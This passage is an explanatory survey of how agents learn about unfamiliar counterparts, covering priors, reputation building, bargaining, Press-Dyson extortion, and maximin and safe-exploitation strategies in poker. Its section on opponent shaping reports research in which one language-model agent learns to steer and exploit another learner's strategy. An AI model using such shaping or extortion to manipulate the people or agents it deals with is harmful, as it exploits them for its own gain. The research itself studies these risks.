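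This is some evidence that a wrong prior can help, since optimism improved results even though it had no influence on who the opponent was. But a single mistake did little damage in these games, because payoffs in each round ranged only from 1 to 4 and there were at least 100 rounds in which to recover. The result doesn't carry over to a buyer who could lose 80 on a single lens, or to dealings with a cheat who leaves after the first payment.

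The prior that favoured types with high payoffs for the opponent consistently raised the opponent's payoffs, which is the closest the study comes to exploitation. But combined payoffs also rose, so the opponent's gain may not have come at the algorithm's expense, and none of the opponents was trying to exploit the algorithm's prior.

### When the true type is missing

In practice, an agent's list of possible types may not include the counterpart it is facing. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which the counterpart alternates between left and right, and the agent has to match its choice once. If the agent considers only "always right" and "left, right, right", both hypotheses are wrong about half the time, but the agent still succeeds by the second round. If its only hypothesis is the reverse of the true pattern, it chooses the wrong side every time and never completes the task. The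 harm from a missing type therefore depends on the task as well as on how wrong the agent's hypotheses are.

Albrecht and colleagues point out that a type's posterior probability ranks it against the others on the list and doesn't measure whether it is true. The probability can therefore be high even when every type on the list is wrong. Suppose the agent that knows only honest sellers (who fail 5% of the time) and cheats (who fail 50% of the time) meets a seller who fails 20% of the time. After 100 deals with 20 failures, the odds that the seller is a cheat have fallen by a factor of about 200. An agent that started with even odds is now more than 99% sure that the seller is honest.

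Suppose the agent gains 20 from each delivery and loses 80 from each failure, as in the lens deal. It then expects to gain an average of 15 per deal with this seller, but its actual average is zero. More experience only makes it more confident in the wrong estimate. A seller that knew which two types the agent was considering could choose a failure rate that would keep the agent making this mistake.

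A simple count would reveal the error, since an honest seller would almost never fail 20 times in 100. The statistical test in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* similarly compares the counterpart's actual moves with moves generated from the hypothesised type, and rejects the hypothesis if the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. The agent can then consider new types or fall back on a strategy that guarantees its security value. It can also include on its list of types a model that learns the counterpart's behaviour from scratch.

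The starting belief can matter permanently, even when each agent sees every move the other makes, if neither considers that the other is learning too. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a game in which two players get 1 each if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Both are fictitious players, so each treats the other as having fixed habits. If each starts out thinking the other is slightly more likely to choose B, both choose A. Each then thinks the other is more likely to choose A, so both choose B. With the starting weights in the example, they go on matching forever and get 0 every round. If just one of them had started out expecting A, they would have chosen different actions from the first round.

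### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

In all these cases the agent saw how its counterpart behaved, but an agent that refuses to deal never does. In the earlier trust example, the agent stayed out because it believed that only half of all strangers were honest, when 80% were. By staying out, it never sees the evidence that would change its mind. An agent that trusts too readily loses money, but it soon learns from those losses that it was wrong.

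Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, gave the general definition. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct about that too.

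Such errors can cost more than the ones people notice. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) compare losses that players in laboratory games could recognise from their own experience with losses they could discover only by trying something else. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Proposers' hidden losses from making the wrong offer were three to five times the losses responders knowingly took by rejecting offers.

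The same paper measures how well a rational learner recovers from each kind of error. The learner can take a safe payoff of 0 or try an unfamiliar option that pays +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, which is much like choosing whether to deal with strangers. It chooses optimally given its beliefs, and takes into account what it might learn by trying. The score is the share of time spent on the right choice, with earlier rounds counting for more. An impatient learner values the next round half as much as the current one, and a patient learner values it 90% as much. Here the results are restated as chances of success:

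| Believed chance of success | True chance | Score if impatient | Score if patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 5% | not simulated | 0.71 |
| 40% | 60% | 0 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 95% | not simulated | 0.97 |

The over-optimistic learners, in the top three rows, always find out eventually, but they lose some reward in the process. The pessimists tend either to find out or to learn nothing. The impatient ones never try the unfamiliar option. A patient learner that is only mildly pessimistic does try it, because a good option would keep producing rewards for a long time, and it does slightly better than a patient learner with the opposite error. But a patient learner that puts the chance at 25% when it is 75% never tries the option. Excessive suspicion can therefore be permanent if it is strong enough or if the agent cares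 little about the future.

These priors were weak, equivalent to only four or five past observations, and a firmer belief would be harder to shift. The unfamiliar option also had a fixed chance of success, whereas a population of strangers may change once cheats hear that an agent has started dealing with strangers.

In Fudenberg and Levine's *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (1993), players meet at random and see only what happens in their own matches. If they live long enough and are very patient, they experiment enough to bring play close to a Nash equilibrium. Copies of a software agent might need less patience if they pooled their records, because each could learn from the others' experiments.

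Experiments can also mislead if they are too small. Fudenberg and Levine imagine an international agency that makes two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and all the investment goes to the other. The agency concludes that investment depends on monopolies. Its evidence is accurate but only covers one country refusing at a time. If both refused, investors would still invest in both, and average welfare per country would be 4 instead of 3.3. A purchasing agent that tests strangers with small orders could make a similar mistake, because it would learn only how they treat small orders.

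## How can a counterpart profit by managing what is believed about it?

A counterpart that expects the agent to update its beliefs can choose its early moves for the impression they leave. For example, a seller may fill small orders honestly to win a large one. Most of the counterparts in the previous section didn't consider what the agent would learn from them. Managing the agent's beliefs doesn't always harm it, and in the best-known example both sides gain.

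### Pretending to reciprocate

In experiments, people who play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times often cooperate for a while and end up better off than if they had defected throughout. Yet they seem to have no reason to cooperate. If the game lasts exactly 1,000 rounds, both players defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to protect in round 999 either, and the same reasoning works backwards to the first round.

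Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about the other player can explain cooperation in such a game. In their main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. An ordinary player who defects first reveals that it isn't playing tit-for-tat, which never defects first. Both players then defect for the rest of the game, so the ordinary player gains from its early defection in only one round. By imitating tit-for-tat, it keeps the other player unsure and gives that player a reason to go on cooperating.

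With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects) and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, their formula implies that the ordinary player imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain. With a 1% chance, the threshold is 602 rounds. Neither threshold depends on the length of the game. If the players also avoid any equilibrium that another would improve on, a 1,000-round game with a 10% chance of tit-for-tat has at least 937 rounds of mutual cooperation. These bounds are loose. Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which theirs allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one.

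This can work even if nobody is fooled. In one variant, the second player knows that the first is ordinary, but the first isn't sure the second knows. The first player imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the second, who acts deceived because it also benefits from the cooperation. An agent's behavior can therefore depend on what it thinks its counterpart believes, which a test of the agent's own prior about strangers could miss.

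The effect also depends on which unusual type the players have in mind. A 10% chance that the counterpart always cooperates gives a player no reason to cooperate, because that type never retaliates. Wolitzky's 2024 lecture *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* describes a more general result from 1986. By choosing the right unlikely type, a theorist can support almost any average payoffs that give every player more than the one-shot equilibrium does. The theory therefore predicts little until someone specifies the prior. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the version in which the unusual type plays tit-for-tat, and found that it seemed to predict people's behaviour well.

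### How many rounds a reputation takes

Much sharper predictions are possible when one patient player meets a series of opponents who each play once. The standard example is a chain store that faces 1,000 possible rivals, one after another. If a rival stays out, the store gets 2 and the rival gets 0. If the rival enters, the store can fight, which gives each of them −1, or accommodate, which gives the store 0 and the rival 1. A rival should stay out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not.

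Each rival has seen how the store treated earlier rivals and assigns a small probability, *m*, to the store being a commitment type, a player that follows one fixed strategy whatever the other side does. Here the commitment type always fights. An ordinary store would rather accommodate any single rival, but it can imitate the commitment type by fighting. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) shows that there is a limit to how much the store can lose by doing this.

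The proof, which Manea (2016) sets out in the lecture *Reputation*, takes only a few lines. A commitment type is certain to fight, so after each fight Bayes' rule gives:

new probability of commitment type = old probability ÷ probability that rivals gave to a fight

Suppose rivals yield once they expect a fight with probability *q*. A rival that enters must have expected a fight with a probability below *q*, so each fight multiplies the probability of the commitment type by more than 1/*q*. That probability can't exceed 1, so the number of fights, *K*, has a limit:

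*m* × (1/*q*)^*K* ≤ 1, and therefore *K* ≤ log *m* / log *q*

| Prior probability of commitment type | Limit if rivals yield at *q* = 0.5 | Limit if rivals yield at *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 20.6 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 41.3 |

With a prior of 1%, at most six of the 1,000 rivals enter and face a fight. A store that always fights therefore earns at least 1,982 in total, compared with 0 if it accommodates everyone. The store benefits even though the rivals think it is probably ordinary, because expecting a fight is enough to keep them out, whatever the store's motive.

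The rivals needn't be mistaken, either. One store in a hundred may really be committed to fighting, and the others fight too, so the rivals are right to stay out. They would each earn 1 if they knew that the store was ordinary and it accommodated them. The store profits because they don't know which kind it is, so correcting a biased prior about the population of stores wouldn't stop it.

The guarantee comes close to the payoff from an open commitment only if the store is patient enough that its early losses matter little. The relationship must also last long enough, and *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that some games may end before the long-lived player has enough rounds to build a reputation.

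Opponents must also see the behaviour meant to convince them. A store shows its toughness to the rivals who doubt it, but an honest seller can't show its honesty to doubtful buyers if they stay away. Fudenberg and Levine have to modify their result for games where players take turns, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer. For the same reason, a newcomer to a market may find it easier to become known as tough than as honest.

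A counterpart can also profit by exploiting its good reputation. Wolitzky describes a model in which opponents observe a long-lived player's actions imperfectly. Once they are nearly sure that the player behaves well, they attribute a single bad result to chance, so it can cheat occasionally. It cheats often enough that its reputation eventually disappears. In another model, buyers see only a limited number of past rounds, and a seller cheats whenever its visible record is clean. Trust then gradually rebuilds until the seller cheats again. A purchasing agent that checks only a seller's recent reviews could be exploited in the same way.

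### When the other side is patient too

The bound can fail if the opponent also cares about the future. Such an opponent may never yield because it suspects that the counterpart would punish it as soon as it did, and nothing it observes while resisting can remove that suspicion. Wolitzky notes that random errors in what players observe can restore the bound, because the opponent then learns about the counterpart's whole strategy. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* finds that a commitment type still guarantees a player something against a patient opponent, but generally less than against a series of short-lived opponents.

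Two patient players can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. In one of Wolitzky's examples, both get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. If that chance is small enough and the players are patient enough, there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing, even though it seems that either could bring about the good outcome by choosing B until the other followed. The time one player is willing to spend demonstrating B grows in proportion to how convinced the other must be before it responds.

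### Bargaining with someone who may be stubborn

In most bargaining, both parties can try to appear committed. In the lens market, any price between 60 and 100 benefits both sides, so there is a surplus of 40 to divide. Suppose a stubborn seller always insists on 84 and a stubborn buyer always insists on 76, so each wants 24 of the 40. An ordinary seller or buyer would settle for less but can imitate the stubborn type.

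Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, showed that this becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Each ordinary party concedes at a rate that keeps waiting just worthwhile for the other. The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be truly stubborn. In equilibrium, both parties must become certain of the other's stubbornness at the same moment, because an ordinary party would give in as soon as it knew the other never would.

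A party that starts out less likely to be stubborn has to catch up, and it does so by sometimes conceding at once. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives a formula for how often. It is particularly simple when both sides are equally impatient and demand equal shares:

probability of conceding at once = 1 − (weaker party's probability of being stubborn ÷ stronger party's probability)

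If the buyer is stubborn with probability 1% and the seller with probability 10%, the buyer accepts 84 at once 90% of the time. If it refuses, the probability that it is stubborn rises from 1% to 10%, the same as the seller's, and the two sides keep bargaining.

An ordinary seller then gains 23.2 on average and an ordinary buyer gains 16. If both had started at 10%, each would have gained 16 and the other 8 would have been lost to delay. The seller's extra 7.2 therefore comes from avoiding delay, since the buyer gets 16 either way. But if the buyer had been the one with the 10% probability, it would have gained 23.2. A seller that can overturn that advantage by appearing still more stubborn reduces the buyer's gain by 7.2.

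The result is harsher when only one side might be stubborn. Abreu and Gul build on an analysis of this case by Roger Myerson. In it, if the parties can make offers frequently, the one known to be reasonable gives the other what a stubborn party would demand without delay, however unlikely it is that the other is stubborn. If the seller might be a type that insists on 96, a buyer known to accept any profitable price ends up with 4 of the 40. Publishing that a purchasing agent is always reasonable could therefore be expensive for its owner.

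As the probability that each side is stubborn becomes very small, the delay disappears and the division depends on patience. With many possible stubborn demands, Abreu and Gul find that each side's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate. A buyer that discounts the future twice as fast as the seller gets one third of the 40.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (*Bargaining and reputation*, 2015) ran this model in the laboratory. They built stubborn types into the game, and participants imitated those types, as the theory predicts.

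### Extorting an agent that adapts

In these reputation models, the opponents know that an ordinary counterpart may be pretending. Many learning programs make the simpler assumption that the other side is a fixed part of the environment. They try different actions and repeat the ones that work well.

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player can take advantage of this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who reacts only to the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs. In the extortionate version, the player's gain above the payoff for mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its opponent's gain.

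Here is one such strategy for the payoffs used above. After each kind of round, the extortioner cooperates with these probabilities:

- 80% if both cooperated
- 10% if it cooperated and the agent defected
- 60% if it defected and the agent cooperated
- 0% if both defected

The extortioner's average payoff then exceeds 1 by exactly twice as much as the agent's, whatever the agent does. The table shows this for an agent that cooperates at random at three different rates.

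| How often the agent cooperates | Agent's average payoff | Extortioner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 1.74 | 2.47 |
| Always | 2.25 | 3.50 |

Against an extortioner, an agent that considers only its own payoff does better the more it cooperates, so it ends up always cooperating. This is the best response if the extortioner's strategy will never change. But the extortioner may have chosen that strategy only because it expected the agent to adapt, and ordinary mutual cooperation would give the agent a payoff of 3.

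Press and Dyson's abstract, reprinted in The Aperiodical, states that only a player with a theory of mind about its opponent can do better, and that the contest then becomes an ultimatum game. The extortioner in effect proposes an unequal split, which the agent can reject by defecting. In this example, the agent loses 1.25 a round by rejecting the split and the extortioner loses 2.5, so an attentive extortioner has the stronger reason to give way. *Outlearning extortioners* calls strategies that refuse to adapt in this way "unbending" and argues that they can foster fairness and cooperation.

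However, refusing helps the agent only if the extortioner can change. Against a program that will run the same rule forever, refusing loses the agent 1.25 a round. The agent has to guess which kind of counterpart it has met, and that guess is another baseline assumption.

People seem to make this distinction. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer strategies that were either extortionate or generous. Extortion earned more when the game was long and people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortioners ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as often with extortioners as with generous players, possibly because they saw no point in punishing a machine.

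### Steering how a counterpart learns

Press and Dyson's form of extortion uses a fixed rule. A program can also learn from experience how its behaviour changes the way a counterpart learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces the idea to LOLA, a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent uses an explicit model of how its opponent updates its strategy. M-FOS, a 2022 successor, does not need this model because it learns from the effects of its actions over many of the opponent's updates.

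*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this second approach to language models. Two copies of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model played a series of five 20-round games. One copy, the learner, treated its opponent as part of a fixed environment and updated its strategy after every game. The other, the shaper, could see a running count of outcomes from all the games so far and updated only after the whole series. Its training therefore rewarded moves that changed the learner's later behaviour in the shaper's favour.

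The researchers used four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defected. In chicken, a player who goes straight while the other swerves gets 3 to the other's 1, but both get −5 if neither swerves. In stag hunt, two players who both hunt a stag get 4 each and two who both hunt hares get 1 each, while a lone stag hunter gets 0 and the other player gets 3. The fourth game was matching pennies. After training, the average payoffs per round were:

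| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back to a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally withdrew cooperation gradually. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that no Press-Dyson extortion strategy could have earned as much. An ordinary learner that could see a count of outcomes within each game still ended in mutual defection, so the shaper's extra information didn't explain the result.

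The learner's payoff of 0.10 is far below its security value of 1. Its assumption that the shaper was fixed can't fully explain this loss. By the end, the shaper was defecting almost every time, and the best response to a fixed opponent that always defects is to defect. The learner must also have failed to discover this, perhaps because its strategy changed only slightly after each game and it rarely tried anything else. A better learning rule might have protected it even with the same assumption.

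The researchers also used different labels for the two actions to create learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The outcome was almost the same in each case. The learners ended up with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 a round, respectively, while the shaper always earned at least 3.95. The shaper had to cooperate for longer with the less cooperative learners before it could exploit them.

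In the experiments by Albrecht and colleagues, by contrast, an agent's prior had lasting effects on its payoffs. None of their opponents was trying to exploit the agent, whereas the shaper had a reason to undo an unfavourable start and enough time to do it. Willingness to cooperate isn't a direct measure of belief, but the shaper's result suggests that when a counterpart can shape an agent's learning, how the agent learns can matter more than where it starts.

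Shaping made both players better off in stag hunt. Every run with shaping ended with both players hunting stags, while 90% of the runs without it ended with both hunting hares. In a variant of the prisoner's dilemma where the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation was raised from 3 to 6, the shaper led the learner to cooperate, and the learner earned 2.86 a round instead of 1. A shaper can thus exploit a learner or coordinate with it, depending on its own rewards.

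Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games where two players each had two actions and couldn't talk to each other. The learner also changed its weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) after every game, so the experiment doesn't show that a shaper could do the same to a model with fixed weights.

It is unclear whether larger models would resist better. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models in a hide-and-seek game against an opponent that models how another agent learns. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. Asking models for more reasoning didn't consistently help either. There is no sign in these results that size protected the models, but some of the comparisons differed in prompts and computing budgets, so they don't establish that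 it made them worse.

Training can provide some protection. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping, to train the agents described earlier that led an opponent to cooperate. The training aimed for outcomes that benefit both sides without making the agents exploitable.

### When both sides can extort

An agent whose weights never change can still be extorted, because it may adapt to what it sees during a single game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small neural networks, not language models. The networks played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1.

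A network was first trained against many randomly chosen fixed strategies, and it learned to identify the strategy it faced and switch to the best response during the game. It was then frozen, and a new network was trained against it. The frozen network was vulnerable because it was good at adapting to strangers, and the new network learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 a round with one training method and about 1.25 with another.

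When two extortioners played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect. With one of the two methods, however, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. Networks also learned to cooperate if they spent half their training games with another learner and half with random fixed strategies, without being told which was which.

In experiments by Weis and colleagues, the networks learned to cooperate only when they had to work out what kind of opponent they faced. When they were told this at the start of each game, they ended up defecting against each other. They no longer needed to infer a stranger's strategy from its moves, so they had less reason to develop the adaptability that lets two learners push each other towards cooperation. They also ended up defecting when they trained only against another learner. However, an agent that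 has to find out whom it is dealing with is easier to exploit.

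## Is it safer to assume the worst?

An agent can protect itself against misjudging strangers by choosing the strategy whose worst possible result is best. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy, and the payoff it guarantees is the agent's security value. A maximin player makes the most pessimistic baseline assumption possible, which *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) describes as everyone else trying to minimise its payoff, even at their own expense.

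In a two-player zero-sum game, assuming the worst is reasonable because whatever helps the opponent hurts the agent. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the maximin strategies of such a game are also its equilibrium strategies, so their exploitability is zero. But they may gain little from opponents who play badly.

### The price of caution in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss scores -1. The maximin strategy is to play each move a third of the time. It averages 0 against every opponent, even one that always plays rock.

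Now suppose the agent believes its opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper would earn 0.25 a round, since paper would win half the rounds and lose a quarter. But if the belief is wrong, or the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the agent could lose 1 a round.

The agent could compromise by playing paper with probability *w* and the uniform mix otherwise. It would then earn 0.25*w* if the belief is right and risk losing *w*. This isn't the best compromise, because the uniform mix includes scissors, the worst move against an opponent that favours rock. Replacing all the scissors with paper and still playing rock a third of the time earns twice as much for the same risk:

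| Strategy | Average gain if the belief is right | Average loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with *w* = 1/3, uniform mix otherwise | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

Rock helps because it beats the scissors that an opponent would use against paper. The mix of paper and rock gets two thirds of the possible profit for one third of the risk.

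The best choice depends on how much the agent trusts its belief about the opponent. Suppose that with probability *q* the opponent plays as expected, and otherwise knows the agent's strategy and plays the best response to it. The agent should then use the uniform mix if *q* is below two thirds, the mix of paper and rock if *q* is between two thirds and eight ninths, and paper alone if *q* is above eight ninths.

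### Robust counter-strategies in poker

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, used the same idea in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They took seven poker programs, modeled each one from its play, typically over 5 million hands, and computed a near-best response to each model. Each response then played all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player that always folds loses 750.

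The near-best responses did very well against their intended targets and usually badly against other opponents. The response to PsOpti4, an early near-equilibrium program, lost to all seven others, including A60, a program so weak that the response designed for it won 2,170 a hand.

To make the counter-strategies more robust, Johanson and colleagues solved a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise do whatever it likes. They proved that the resulting strategy does at least as well against the model as any other strategy that is no more exploitable. They chose *p* to keep exploitability at about 100. The results for the strategies aimed at PsOpti4, with the near-equilibrium program for comparison, were:

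| Strategy | Winnings from PsOpti4 | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best response | 137 | −129 |
| Robust counter-strategy | 85 | 43 |
| Near-equilibrium play | 36 | 56 |

The robust strategy kept about 60% of the winnings from PsOpti4 and still made a profit on average. But the cautious strategy, near-equilibrium play, averaged more, so an agent that knew nothing about its opponent would have done better with it.

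An agent can also try to find out what works during the match. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four robust counter-strategies and let it choose among them based on its results over 1,000 hands. Against two independently developed competition programs, it won more than the near-equilibrium player did, while a similar program that chose among near-best responses did poorly. This test resembles meeting a stranger more than any other part of the study, and the successful program neither assumed the worst nor relied fully on its models.

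The agent in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) starts with an equilibrium strategy in Leduc poker and looks for statistically reliable departures from equilibrium in the opponent's play. Before using a new counter-strategy, it calculates how much the worst possible opponent could win from it, and discards the strategy if the amount exceeds a set budget. A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's profit but can't push its expected loss over the budget. Against one opponent that made many small errors, a strategy computed with *p* = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Alternating at random between equilibrium play and a best response, as in the *w* compromise above, exceeded the budget 13.6 times over.

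These guarantees require computing the worst case, which is feasible in Leduc but not in much larger games. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an agent that isn't trying to exploit anyone may be exploitable because of limits on computation.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking any of its security value. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows how to do this when the opponent makes "gifts", meaning mistakes that would lower the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. The agent keeps a running total of these gifts and never risks more than the total.

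Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against the uniform mix. Suppose we add a fourth move that loses to the other three. An opponent that plays it against the uniform mix gives the agent one point. The agent can then play paper for certain in the next round, and even if the opponent plays scissors, the agent will be no worse off than if it had received no gift and played safe. Lucky wins don't count as gifts, because an agent that gambled after them and played safe after unlucky losses would lose on average against a good opponent.

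Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, adapted these methods for agents that have only an approximate equilibrium strategy. They tested them in a six-card version of Kuhn poker, another miniature form of the game. The agent always moved first, a disadvantage that costs about 0.061 a hand in equilibrium. With the most accurate starting strategy, the version that risks what it has won in expectation had these average payoffs per hand:

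| Opponent | Safe exploitation | Equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.270 | 0.141 |
| Plays at random for 100 hands, then plays a best response for 900 | −0.035 | −0.041 |
| Plays a near-equilibrium strategy | −0.061 | −0.061 |

The middle opponent accepts small losses early to set the agent up for larger ones later. The agent still did slightly better than equilibrium play, because it limited its later risks based on what it had gained from the opponent's mistakes in the first 100 hands.

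An agent can exploit an opponent without gifts if it accepts a small fixed risk. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated symmetric zero-sum games in which a player sees only its own results. It proves that the player can limit its total expected loss to a constant, however long the game lasts, and still win an amount proportional to the number of rounds if the opponent keeps playing a fixed, exploitable strategy. The proof requires the equilibrium strategy to use every move, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The algorithm starts by putting almost all its weight on this safe strategy and a little on another that it learns during play. It doubles the weight on the learned strategy whenever the safe one appears to be doing too badly by comparison.

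### Why the argument weakens when interests overlap

Outside two-player zero-sum games, maximin and equilibrium strategies can differ, and Ganzfried calls maximin play "exceedingly conservative". A counterpart in a mixed-motive game usually has no reason to accept a worse outcome just to hurt the agent, so an agent that prepares for this can end up worse off.

In the stag hunt described earlier, two stag hunters get 4 each, two hare hunters get 1 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0 while the other player gets 3. Hunting hares guarantees at least 1, while hunting the stag guarantees nothing. Two maximin agents therefore hunt hares, and each gets 3 less than if both had hunted the stag, even though nobody exploits them.

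Agents that act on their beliefs can reach the same outcome. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other player will join in is above 50%. Suppose two agents each put that chance at 40%, based on the equivalent of five past observations. Both hunt hares, and after five rounds each has lowered its estimate to 20%. Their predictions are correct, but each may mistake the other's caution for unwillingness to cooperate, when either would have hunted the stag if it had expected the other to join in. Evidence that the other player will cooperate could still change these agents' minds, whereas a strict maximin agent would ignore it.

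A pessimistic agent can also be exploited. In Ganzfried's version of chicken, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A maximin driver always swerves, because swerving guarantees at least −1. An opponent who knows this can go straight and get 1 every time.

Swerving is the best response to a driver who is truly committed to going straight, but the maximin driver also swerves for bluffers. If it went straight just over 10% of the time, a self-interested opponent would do better to swerve. The maximin driver still gets its security value, so it loses only relative to what it could have earned by going straight against a bluffer.

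Whether a maximin agent gives in to a threat depends on what it includes in the worst case. Suppose a seller demands 10 from a buyer and threatens to do 50 worth of damage to the buyer's reputation. If payment reliably prevents the damage, a maximin buyer pays, since losing 10 is better than losing 50. If the seller might take the money and do the damage anyway, the buyer refuses, since it could lose 60 by paying but only 50 by refusing. A threat therefore works best on a maximin agent when whoever makes it can guarantee not to carry it out once paid.

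### When pessimism is justified

Pessimism is more reasonable when a loss is irreversible. An agent that loses its whole budget, or its owner's permission to trade, also loses the profits from all its later deals and can't use the loss to make better decisions. In the earlier example, with a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, the trust threshold was 60%. If being cheated would also cost the agent 94 in future profits, the threshold rises to about 96%.

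The case for assuming the worst is stronger when counterparts are anonymous, because a cheat who can return under a new name has no reputation to protect and needn't fear retaliation. It is also stronger when attackers can choose their targets. If an attacker can search thousands of agents for one with a particular weakness, an agent with that weakness is much more likely to face a worst case that would otherwise be rare.

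Caution may not even lower an agent's average payoff. Ganzfried describes a security game in which a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. In his example, the defender's maximin strategy, which maximizes its worst-case average payoff, guarantees about −0.96, the same as the defender averages in equilibrium. But if the defender uses its equilibrium strategy and the attacker always attacks the first target, the defender averages −3.06. The attacker might do this because it values the targets differently than the defender thinks.

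Ganzfried's own proposal, safe equilibrium, lets the agent choose how pessimistic to be. The agent assumes some probability that its opponent will try to minimise the agent's payoff, and that the opponent will otherwise act in its own interest. In chicken, an agent that assumes only its opponent may be hostile should always swerve once that probability exceeds 10%, because a crash is so much worse than swerving. Ganzfried suggests assuming a higher probability of irrational behaviour in areas such as driving and national security, where a mistake could kill people. In a related method from Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, the agent sets both its confidence in a prediction and the risk it will tolerate if the prediction is wrong.

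### Small first deals and reciprocity

An agent can apply the accounting used for gifts to deals with strangers if the deals can be split into smaller ones. Suppose the agent again gains 4 from a full-sized deal if the counterpart is honest and loses 6 if it cheats. The agent starts with a deal a tenth of that size, which risks 0.6. After each honest deal, it adds the profit to the amount it is willing to risk, so each deal can be two thirds larger than the last, and the sixth can be full-sized.

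However long a cheat waits, the agent never ends up more than 0.6 behind. A cheat that waits for the first full-sized deal takes 6, but by then the agent has earned about 7. With an honest counterpart, the precaution earns the agent about 13 less than five full-sized deals would have. It also doesn't work for a single camera lens, because the buyer can't purchase a tenth of it at a time. And a cheat that can keep changing its name can take 0.6 under each one.

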